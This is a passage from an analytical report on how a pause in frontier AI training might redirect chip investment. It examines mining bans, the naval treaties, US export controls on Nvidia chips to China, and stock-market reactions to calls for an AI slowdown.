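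The effect would be strongest at the start of the supply chain. If cloud companies bought 43% fewer chips, TSMC and the memory makers might need no new capacity for AI, and ASML would lose orders even from customers whose factories were still fairly full. Long lead times and contracts would delay that loss.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to make enormous numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Bitcoin miners use chips that can compute only the function in Bitcoin's puzzle. If mining stops being legal or profitable, these chips can't be switched to graphics, AI or anything else.

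In May 2021, the Chinese government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and provinces shut mines down over the following weeks. The government confirmed a nationwide ban in September. The University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 46% in April to almost zero in July. Bitcoin's worldwide computing power dropped by about half between May and early July but recovered by the end of the year.

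Much of the hardware moved abroad. Chinese owners sold their machines or shipped them to places with cheap electricity, where the main shortage was of sites with enough power. The United States' share of mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's also rose sharply. The ban also made the machines more valuable outside China, because Bitcoin releases new coins at a nearly constant rate and makes mining easier when machines leave. If half the machines stop, each remaining one soon earns about twice as many coins.

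Some mining also continued in secret. By September, Cambridge again attributed about a fifth of the world's mining to China, although such estimates are uncertain because miners can disguise their location.

A training pause in one country could shift purchases to others in the same way. Laboratories could move more easily than the miners did, because they can rent chips in another country without moving hardware. But export rules might prevent owners from shipping the most advanced chips to some countries. Foreign laboratories would also not benefit automatically, as the remaining miners did, though they might gain customers if their models overtook those of the paused laboratories.

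### The end of Ethereum mining

Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, involved solving a puzzle that suited GPUs. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum's developers replaced mining with a system in which people who lock up coins as a deposit confirm transactions. This change, known as the Merge, ended Ethereum mining everywhere at once, with no date for it to resume. Miners had known for years that the change was coming, though the developers had postponed it several times.

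The GPUs could mine other coins, but those coins paid far less. Just before the Merge, Ethereum miners received about 13,000 new coins a day, worth roughly $20 million. The largest alternative for GPUs, Ethereum Classic, paid out about $0.6 million a day. If all the GPUs had moved there, average income per machine would have fallen by about 97%, often to less than the cost of electricity. Computing power on Ethereum Classic rose several-fold within hours of the Merge, then fell back as miners gave up.

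Many owners sold their cards to video-game players, and these used cards competed with new ones. But Nvidia's gaming revenue had already fallen 44% in one quarter, from $3.6 billion to $2.0 billion, before the Merge. By then, falling cryptocurrency prices had made mining less profitable, and people were buying fewer computers after the pandemic. Nvidia could not determine how much of the drop was due to mining.

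A few miners moved into cloud computing. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner in 2017 and started renting out GPUs in 2019. It stopped mining at the Merge, and its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. Most of that growth came from new data-centre GPUs, so CoreWeave is weak evidence that mining GPUs were reused for AI. Most mining cards had too little memory for large AI models and lacked the fast links those models need. CoreWeave probably benefited more from its experience of running GPUs on a large scale than from the old cards.

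Owners of more specialised hardware had fewer choices. Nvidia sold about $550 million of cards made for mining in the year to January 2022. These cards had no display output, so miners could not resell them to ordinary gamers. Some miners had also bought chips designed only for Ethereum's puzzle, and they could use these to mine Ethereum Classic but not for anything outside mining. Most AI accelerators are more like ordinary GPUs than like this specialised hardware.

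### Nvidia's unsold stock in 2018

Nvidia had been through a mining slump four years earlier. The price of Ethereum's coin fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to around $100 in December, and miners stopped buying GPUs. Retailers still had large stocks of mid-range cards, so they ordered few new ones.

Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46% in one quarter, from $1.76 billion to $954 million, partly because of weak sales in China and a slow start for a new generation of graphics cards. It did not pass its earlier level until the autumn of 2020. Nvidia's own stock of unsold products roughly doubled over the financial year, to $1.6 billion. The company still raised research spending 19% the following year, from $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion, partly because its data-centre business was growing.

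The stock grew so large partly because Nvidia did not know how many of its gaming cards miners were buying. In 2022, it paid $5.5 million to settle a US regulator's charge that it had failed to tell investors how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales.

Nvidia similarly can't see tenants' plans in cloud companies' orders, so it might keep building chips for training after that demand had disappeared. It also has much more at risk now. The $390 billion it has promised suppliers is more than three times its latest quarterly revenue, whereas its unsold stock in early 2019 was worth less than one quarter's revenue. But Nvidia negotiates directly with its largest AI customers, so it should know more about them than it did about the buyers of gaming cards.

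### AI Impacts' search for overhang

Demand can return after a halt without technical progress catching up to its old trend. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, looked for past cases of catch-up in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* to test the compute overhang argument.

The search covered 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production, and 21 case studies of possible jumps in progress. The researcher checked several hundred graphs for a steady trend, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the trend. The pattern counted as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and the fast growth came from better inputs, such as engines or chips. The researcher separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

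The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947, because factories switched to war production during the Second World War, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, aircraft makers developed jet engines. Once a jet-powered car took the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. AI Impacts adds that few people spent much money on the record, so people might have adopted the jet engine sooner for a more important technology.

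The other cases fit less well:

- The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, stalled and then caught up. The stall came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three new inventions at once.
- Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists replaced designs that had reached their limits.
- The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. AI Impacts could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less just after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.
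- Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to the level of the 1960s, about a tenfold fall. If costs had continued on their earlier trend, they would be about a million times lower, and nobody expects regulators to release a gain of that size.

AI Impacts found no good example of overhang. It still considers overhang plausible after an AI pause, but not the most likely outcome.

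One reason AI Impacts suggests is that temporary bans often last longer than planned or leave stricter rules behind. In 1974, for example, biologists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the strict guidelines that replaced the suspension are still partly in place. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, and the workers are slower to return. Like the critics of the overhang argument, AI Impacts doubts that suppliers would keep up their pace after losing an important customer. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so their absence did not slow engine development, but AI is a major customer for accelerators.

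One reader of AI Impacts' article objected that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, but AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Other critics thought the article's answer for the land speed record should not have been a flat "no", and argued that nuclear engineers had designed better reactors during the years when few companies built any.

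Although the search covered several hundred graphs, it is also weaker evidence than it may seem. AI Impacts does not report how many of the graphs contained a pause imposed from outside, and few technologies have had one. If only a handful did, the lack of a perfect match is weak evidence of how often overhang occurs. The argument about suppliers is stronger, because the chip slumps support part of it. When demand collapsed, chipmakers cut new capacity sharply, although they mostly continued their research.

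### The naval treaties

Rival countries once agreed to stop building an expensive kind of machine, the battleship. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. The London treaty of 1930 extended the halt to the end of 1936.

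The Washington Naval Treaty shifted some spending from capital ships to cruisers and aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, so the powers began ordering cruisers of almost exactly that size. The United States also turned two unfinished battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers, and Japan did the same with the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage too. If a limit on pretraining led laboratories to move their chips to reinforcement learning, regulators could likewise limit that.

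Other money left shipbuilding. US naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, though the country was also reducing its forces after the First World War. Ordinary shipyards could build cruisers or merchant ships, but the works that made battleship armour and heavy guns had few other customers. British capacity to make both shrank, and when Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to order some armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Makers of the optical links that join the largest training clusters could be in a similar position during a long pause.

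The published end date also let navies prepare. Britain laid down two new battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the restrictions expired. The purchases had been delayed rather than cancelled, and designers had done much of the work in advance. During a pause with a published end date, laboratories could likewise test methods at permitted sizes and arrange clusters for the day it ended.

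One data set shows the US Navy growing from about 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Most of this growth was due to the war rather than to catching up after a pause, because the United States would have built a huge fleet to fight Japan whether or not it had signed the naval treaties.

AI Impacts later examined naval tonnage figures for many countries. The figures seemed to show overhang for the US and perhaps Italian navies, but not for those of the other great powers. AI Impacts then rejected the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and contained large errors.

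The kind of ship the United States built also changed. During the war it added ten battleships but about 140 aircraft carriers, most of them small escort carriers. Aircraft had improved greatly while battleship building was stopped, so a navy that resumed its 1921 plans would have bought the wrong fleet. Similarly, if reinforcement learning and inference became more important during a long pause, chip buyers might no longer want the pretraining clusters they had postponed.

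### End dates, other uses and who had to comply

Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether buyers knew when the interruption would end, whether the equipment had other uses, and whether the limit applied to everyone.

| Case | Did buyers know the end date? | Did the equipment have other uses? | Did it affect everyone? | Main effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slumps of 2001 and 2008–09 | No | Some | Nearly all chipmakers | Delay of factory spending, small cuts to research |
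| Memory slump, 2022–23 | No | Some, including HBM | All memory makers | Delay, with some money moving to HBM |
| China's Bitcoin ban, 2021 | No planned end | None | No, only China | Machines moved abroad |
| Ethereum's Merge, 2022 | Permanent | Yes, but most paid little | Yes | Resale, and cancellation of new purchases for mining |
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Yes, though the halt was extended once | Shipyards yes, armour and gun works few | The five main naval powers | Cruisers and carriers, then new battleships |

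A temporary training pause would most closely resemble the naval treaties if the main AI powers joined it and set an end date. Buyers would then have reason to delay buying the parts of a cluster needed only for training and buy the rest for permitted work. They might not trust the end date, since the naval powers extended their halt and AI Impacts expects temporary bans to last. The more they doubted the date, the more they would behave like chipmakers in 2001 and 2009, when nobody knew how long the slump would last. If only one country paused, China's mining ban would be the closer comparison, and much of the spending could move to laboratories elsewhere.

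Like the Merge, a pause would suddenly end one use of a flexible chip, but the remaining uses would be much larger. By the earlier estimates, the five leading laboratories have about 38% of the world's AI computing and use perhaps 60% of that for research, or 23% of the total. If a pause freed all of this research computing, other uses would have to grow by about 30% to use the same chips. After the Merge, Ethereum Classic would have had to pay miners more than 30 times as much to replace their lost income. AI companies should therefore be able to keep most installed accelerators in use at a reasonable price, although new orders would be less secure.

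## What US export controls did to chip designs and vendors

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has rewritten the rule several times since. The controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment in how a limit defined by hardware specifications redirects spending on AI chips. Within months, chip designers were selling weaker versions of the same products, and Chinese companies bought them in large numbers. Much of the switch to Chinese vendors came later, after the US restricted the weaker versions too and the Chinese government began to discourage companies from buying them.

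### The A800 and the H800

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once. One was a score for arithmetic:

score = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bits in each number.

Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Its score is 624 times eight, or 4,992, which is above the export limit of 4,800. Its links to other chips run at 600 GB per second, exactly the limit for link speed.

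Nvidia could make a chip legal to export by lowering either its processing performance or its link speed, and it lowered the link speed. The A800, which Nvidia offered about a month after the rule appeared, was an A100 with links of 400 GB per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB per second to 400. Both kept the full memory and eight-bit arithmetic speed of the original chips.

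Slower links should hurt training more than inference, because chips exchange a lot of data during pretraining. An exchange limited by the links takes 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100. But engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data. DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best open models of 2024, on 2,048 H800s in under two months, with part of each chip reserved to manage communication. The 2022 rule therefore changed which Nvidia chips Chinese laboratories bought without stopping them from training large models.

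### The H20

In October 2023, the Commerce Department stopped considering the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Any chip with a processing performance score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The new rule also covered lower-scoring chips with a high score per square millimetre of silicon, to stop buyers from combining many small, fast chips.

Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, made the opposite compromise. It is a Hopper chip, like the H100, but has 85% less arithmetic performance. It keeps the full-speed links and has more memory. Its score of 2,368 was just under 2,400, where a second tier of restrictions began for chips of its size.

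| Chip | Status for China | Arithmetic score | Links (GB per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Restricted in 2022 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 |
| A800 | Legal until October 2023 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | Restricted in 2022 | 15,832 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | 15,832 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | Licence needed from April 2025 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
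| H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | 15,832 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |

The H20 can perform about 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with 590 for the H100. When a chip generates text for a few users at a time, memory bandwidth limits its speed, so the H20 can be about 19% faster than the H100. Pretraining speed depends on arithmetic speed, and a lab would need 67,000 H20s to match the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts, which makes it less suitable for coding agents than one would expect from its memory bandwidth.

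The change made little difference to Nvidia's suppliers. An H20 uses about as much silicon as an H100 and more HBM, so TSMC and the memory makers received similar orders for each chip. Nvidia bore most of the cost, because it reportedly sold the H20 for $12,000 to $15,000, around half the price of an H100.

### The 2025 licence requirement

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too. This time the limits applied to memory and the links between chips. Chip companies reportedly had to seek approval for accelerators with memory bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second or more, and the H20 had almost three times that.

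Nvidia had been making the H20 only for China and took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and orders it had placed with suppliers. The charge was less than the $5.5 billion it had expected because it could reuse some of the materials. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China.

The government relented in the summer and agreed to license the H20 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, so a chip designed to meet the rules on exports to China had some value elsewhere, though much less than Nvidia had planned.

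Nvidia also designed a replacement around the new limits. The RTX 6000D used GDDR7, the kind of memory found in gaming cards, instead of HBM. Its bandwidth was 1,398 GB per second, 2 GB per second below the threshold.

### The H200 and the position in late 2026

President Trump changed course at the end of 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a full-strength chip from 2023. A rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences for chips scoring below 21,000 with memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. The H200 is well inside both limits, but the B300 exceeds them, with a bandwidth of 8 TB per second and a score above 50,000. The B300 scores that high because the rule counts whichever number format gives the highest score, and the chip is fastest with four-bit numbers.

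Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. Beijing then became the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

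Chinese companies have meanwhile placed large orders for the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that needs no licence. Designed for professional workstations, it has 84 GB of GDDR7 memory and as many processor cores as Nvidia's best gaming card, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each. Orders from all Chinese customers came to more than six million cards, or nearly $70 billion.

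Few of those orders will turn into sales soon. One source told Reuters that partners might get 5–10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to inflate it. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026) adds that Nvidia wants to use most of its 2027 TSMC capacity for Rubin. Even if Nvidia delivered 10% of the six million cards, it would receive about $7 billion, equal to 6% of its revenue in the latest quarter. The buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference.

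The controls originally restricted chip exports to China, but Chinese laboratories could still rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to close that gap by requiring data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences for the most advanced chips (The Straits Times, 2026, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*). It is too early to know whether the rule will move Chinese spending from foreign clouds to domestic chips.

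### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's revenue from China grew for years under the controls. The table uses figures from the company's accounts. These include gaming chips, except in the last row, which covers only licensed Hopper products.

| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
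| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $2.8 billion | 6% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Nvidia's revenue from China was 2.4 times as high in the year to January 2025 as three years earlier, though China's share of the total halved. The 2023 revision of the export controls reduced sales only briefly. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 20–25% to around 5% in the quarter after the revision, before the H20 was widely available. Sales recovered with the H20, then collapsed when that chip also became hard to sell.

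Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, put the company's share of the Chinese market before the controls at about 95%, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He has also said that the controls reduced this share to effectively nothing. The market-research firm IDC, by contrast, found that Nvidia had 34% of the market in the first half of 2026, when it shipped 678,000 data-centre accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products these were. If many were cheap cards with little computing power, Nvidia's share of spending or computing power would be lower than its share of units.

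The loss of the Chinese market does not show in Nvidia's total revenue. The company took in more than four times as much in its latest quarter as in the whole year to January 2023. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, so capacity that might have gone to China went to them instead.

### What Chinese vendors sell

Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company, makes the leading Chinese accelerator, the Ascend. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Ascend output at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the newer 910C. IDC counted 572,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This increase of at most 272,000 replaced about half of the 530,000-unit fall in Nvidia's shipments.

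Among the smaller Chinese vendors, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the market in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. They have grown quickly from a low base. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. Most Chinese accelerators are not GPUs, and in early 2026 shipments of non-GPU accelerators in China passed those of GPUs, reaching 1.016 million units, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

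Eric Xu of Huawei says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year. Both could be right if Huawei passed Nvidia later in the year, or if Xu was counting revenue.

Counting chips overstates how much computing power Huawei supplies. Its Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's 16-bit speed, and the older 910B has about a third. At those speeds, Huawei's 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 had the computing power of roughly 570,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped about five times that much computing power worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

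Huawei compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack and 3.6 times the memory, but uses almost four times as much electricity. CloudMatrix reportedly costs about $8.2 million, compared with around $3 million for the Nvidia rack, so each unit of computing power costs about 60% more.

Huawei plans a much larger system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* describes it as a brute-force approach that uses hundreds of thousands of the later Ascend 950DT chips. The system's advertised eight-bit training speed, 524 × 10^18 operations per second, equals that of about 265,000 H100s.

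The largest measured example, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, using satellite images and other evidence, that it has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and cost about $6.4 billion. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of around 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

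Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while the earlier figures for OpenAI's data centres imply about 1.1 kilowatts. The two power figures may not cover the same equipment, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the efficiency gap between CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack. One data centre is also a poor measure of a country's capacity; the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's computing power.

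Software is another reason to prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds the tools for Chinese chips bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips where they can. Li (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

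Chinese companies show signs of shifting to domestic chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips before releasing a preview in April 2026, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham) treats both as claims that need checking against engineering estimates. Optimising a model to run on a chip is also much easier than training the model on it.

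Chinese officials seem to accept this difference. In July, they reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. The market is therefore dividing by workload, as one would expect from the engineering.

### Factories, memory and equipment

China has also spent heavily on making chips. Its purchases of chipmaking equipment rose by 36% in 2024, to $49.6 billion, about 42% of the world total. Much of that equipment was for making older kinds of chips, and some companies bought machines early because they expected tighter controls. In 2024, the government set up the third round of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). CXMT, the country's main maker of working memory (DRAM), filed at the end of 2025 to raise about 29.5 billion yuan from investors.

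Export controls still limit the equipment Chinese chipmakers can buy, however much they spend. ASML has never been able to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict many other advanced tools. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and adds defects. SemiAnalysis found that SMIC had poor yields (the share of chips that work) on large chips like the Ascend. SMIC also had a commercial reason to give much of its best capacity to phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make.

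Until 2025, Huawei relied on foreign parts for much of its output. Most 910B and 910C processors came from TSMC, and Samsung supplied HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. TSMC no longer supplies Huawei, and the United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, because Huawei has to stay with older manufacturing processes. Multiplying the two gives

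- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220, so Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100, so it would be about 1%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 572,000 Ascends in half a year, which suggests that Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's. Stocks of foreign memory and processors could explain part of the difference. If they do, Huawei's shipments should fall or stall once the stocks run out, unless Chinese memory production grows faster than Epoch AI expects. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend designed that way is not due until 2030.

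### Did the controls create a rival industry?

Huang has long argued that the controls gave Huawei a market worth $50 billion. By excluding the best foreign chips, they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse domestic ones and rewrite their software to run on them. The sales paid for better designs, and the rewritten software made it easier to buy domestic chips again. This is the market-size effect in Acemoglu's model, except that a government rule created the market. Nvidia's fall in share from about 95% to 34% and Cambricon's growth both fit the argument. But Nvidia would have gained from looser controls, so Huang's view is partly an argument for Nvidia's own sales.

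Supporters of the controls reply that China was already committed to replacing foreign chips. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced an industrial plan with targets for domestic chips in 2015. Huawei released a large AI chip in 2019, three years before the controls. In 2026, Beijing kept H200s out even though Washington would have licensed them, which suggests that a lack of alternatives was not the only reason Chinese companies were buying domestic chips.

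China's new AI chip industry is far from meeting demand. By October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $0.9 million) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the shortage will worsen and calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing's import limits contributed to the shortage, so the price of an H200 reflects both US and Chinese policy.

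The two arguments are partly about different questions, since Chinese vendors can take most of the Chinese market and still supply much less computing power than their customers want. The remaining disagreement is about what Chinese companies would have bought, and what Beijing would have funded, if Nvidia had been free to sell everything. The history before 2022 does not settle this, because the United States had already restricted Huawei's suppliers in 2019 and 2020, and some of China's earlier commitment may have been a response to those restrictions.

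Several observations could help separate the effects:

- *Orders after an opening.* If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s and orders for Ascends then fell, scarcity would have been supporting Huawei's sales. If orders held up, Chinese policy or the quality of the chips would be the better explanation.

- *Purchases that nobody required.* State-owned companies may buy Chinese chips because officials tell them to. Voluntary orders from ByteDance or Alibaba, at market prices, would be stronger evidence of a competitive industry.

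- *Industries without comparable controls.* China also built large electric-car and solar-panel industries, with heavy state support and no American ban on selling it the foreign versions. The closer the growth of its AI chip industry is to theirs, the less the controls need to explain.

- *Output over the next two years.* Falling shipments after foreign parts ran out would mean that part of the recent growth had come from stocks rather than from new Chinese capacity.

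The evidence so far suggests that US export controls increased demand for Chinese accelerators, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many China could make. Policy that began before 2022 probably explains more of China's investment in chip factories than the controls do, although the controls made that investment more urgent.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited the quantity of chips each country could import. The United States and 18 close allies faced no national limit. Most other countries could import chips with a combined arithmetic score of 790 million by the end of 2027, which equals

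790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s,

though special licences and an exemption for small orders would have allowed more. American cloud companies that wanted a general permission to build abroad would have had to keep at least half of their computing power at home, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody can measure its effect on purchases. Buyers in countries near their limit would have had good reason to choose hardware for inference because of how the rule counted chips. An H200 has the same score as an H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, and chips below the licensing threshold, such as the H20, did not count at all. The limits on cloud companies would mainly have moved data centres from one country to another.

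### What carries over to a training pause

The speed of Nvidia's redesigns is most relevant to a hardware cap. If a government limited how much arithmetic speed a company could own, designers could offer chips like the H20 within months by disabling part of an existing product, and money would keep going to the same vendors and factories. A limit on operations in one training run would give designers no reason to disable anything, since every chip would stay legal. Buyers might still choose more memory bandwidth, but on full-strength chips that they could use for training again later.

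The H20 also shows the risk of designing a chip around a temporary rule. It lasted little more than a year before the government changed the limits, which is less time than it takes to design a custom chip from scratch. During a pause with uncertain terms, vendors would probably modify existing accelerators and put off new designs that only made sense under the pause.

China's move to domestic vendors is a weaker guide to the effects of a pause. It depended on a rule that excluded foreign suppliers from China and on a government that wanted to replace them. A pause would let all vendors, including Nvidia, Google and Huawei, keep selling chips, and laboratories could not avoid it by changing supplier. A pause in the United States alone would help foreign laboratories first, and would help foreign chip companies only if those laboratories bought from them.

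A pause would probably also move prices in the opposite direction from the controls. The controls left Chinese companies unable to get the training chips they wanted, so prices rose and investors had a reason to pay for new factories. A pause would leave the chips available but reduce what buyers could do with them, so it would tend to lower prices and discourage new factories. When Nvidia lost Chinese customers, laboratories elsewhere bought the chips. A worldwide pause would restrict those laboratories too, so the replacement demand would have to come from inference.

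Export controls have started to require some of the information that regulators would need to enforce a pause on large training runs. For most of their history, the controls tracked where chips went, which gave regulators little information about how the chips were used. The November 2026 rule makes some data centres identify who uses their chips. Enforcing a pause would also require a record of how many operations each customer used in a single training run.

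## How share prices reacted to calls for a slowdown

Chip shares fell about 6% on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of rival companies agreed with him. Many had recovered by Thursday. Investors seem to have thought slower development could hurt chipmakers, especially those that supply new factories and very large clusters. But Amodei opposed a pause, so these price changes are poor evidence of what an enforced pause would do.

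### Nvidia's abnormal return

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement was due to a piece of news. The analyst works out from earlier months how the share usually moves with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. α is its average daily drift, which is close enough to zero to ignore over one day.

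Nvidia closed down 3.4%, according to both Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.56%. If Nvidia's β is 1.5 (an assumption), its abnormal return was

−3.36 − (1.5 × −0.48) ≈ −2.6%.

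The estimate is −2.9% with a β of 1 and −2.4% with a β of 2, so the choice of β matters little. The choice of market index matters much more, because Nvidia did 2.5 percentage points better than the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks 30 chip companies. The SOX fell 5.86%, according to *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (金融界, 2026). *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) also reported a fall of almost 6% that morning.

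A fall of 2.6% is also not unusual for a volatile share. If Nvidia's price typically moves 2.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, it would move at least 2.6% in either direction on about three days in ten. The simultaneous fall in the shares of all 30 companies in the index is stronger evidence.

Other news that day could have contributed to the fall in chip shares. Oil prices rose, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. But the yield ended the day at 4.98%, compared with 4.96% on Friday, and more S&P 500 shares rose than fell. Among software companies, Autodesk gained 7.8% and Adobe 5.3%. Investors had worried that AI would take business from these companies, so a slowdown would help them, whereas expensive oil would not. The calls for a slowdown were probably the main cause of the fall, although Choe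 notes that AI shares had already been under pressure because investors thought they had become too expensive.

### Equipment makers and optical suppliers

The table combines closing figures from 金融界, the South Korean outlet iNews24 and TMTPost's *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股* (2026).

| Group | Fall on 14 September |
|---|---|
| GPU vendors | Nvidia 3.4%, AMD 4.4% |
| Custom-chip partners | Broadcom 4.8%, Marvell 7.3% |
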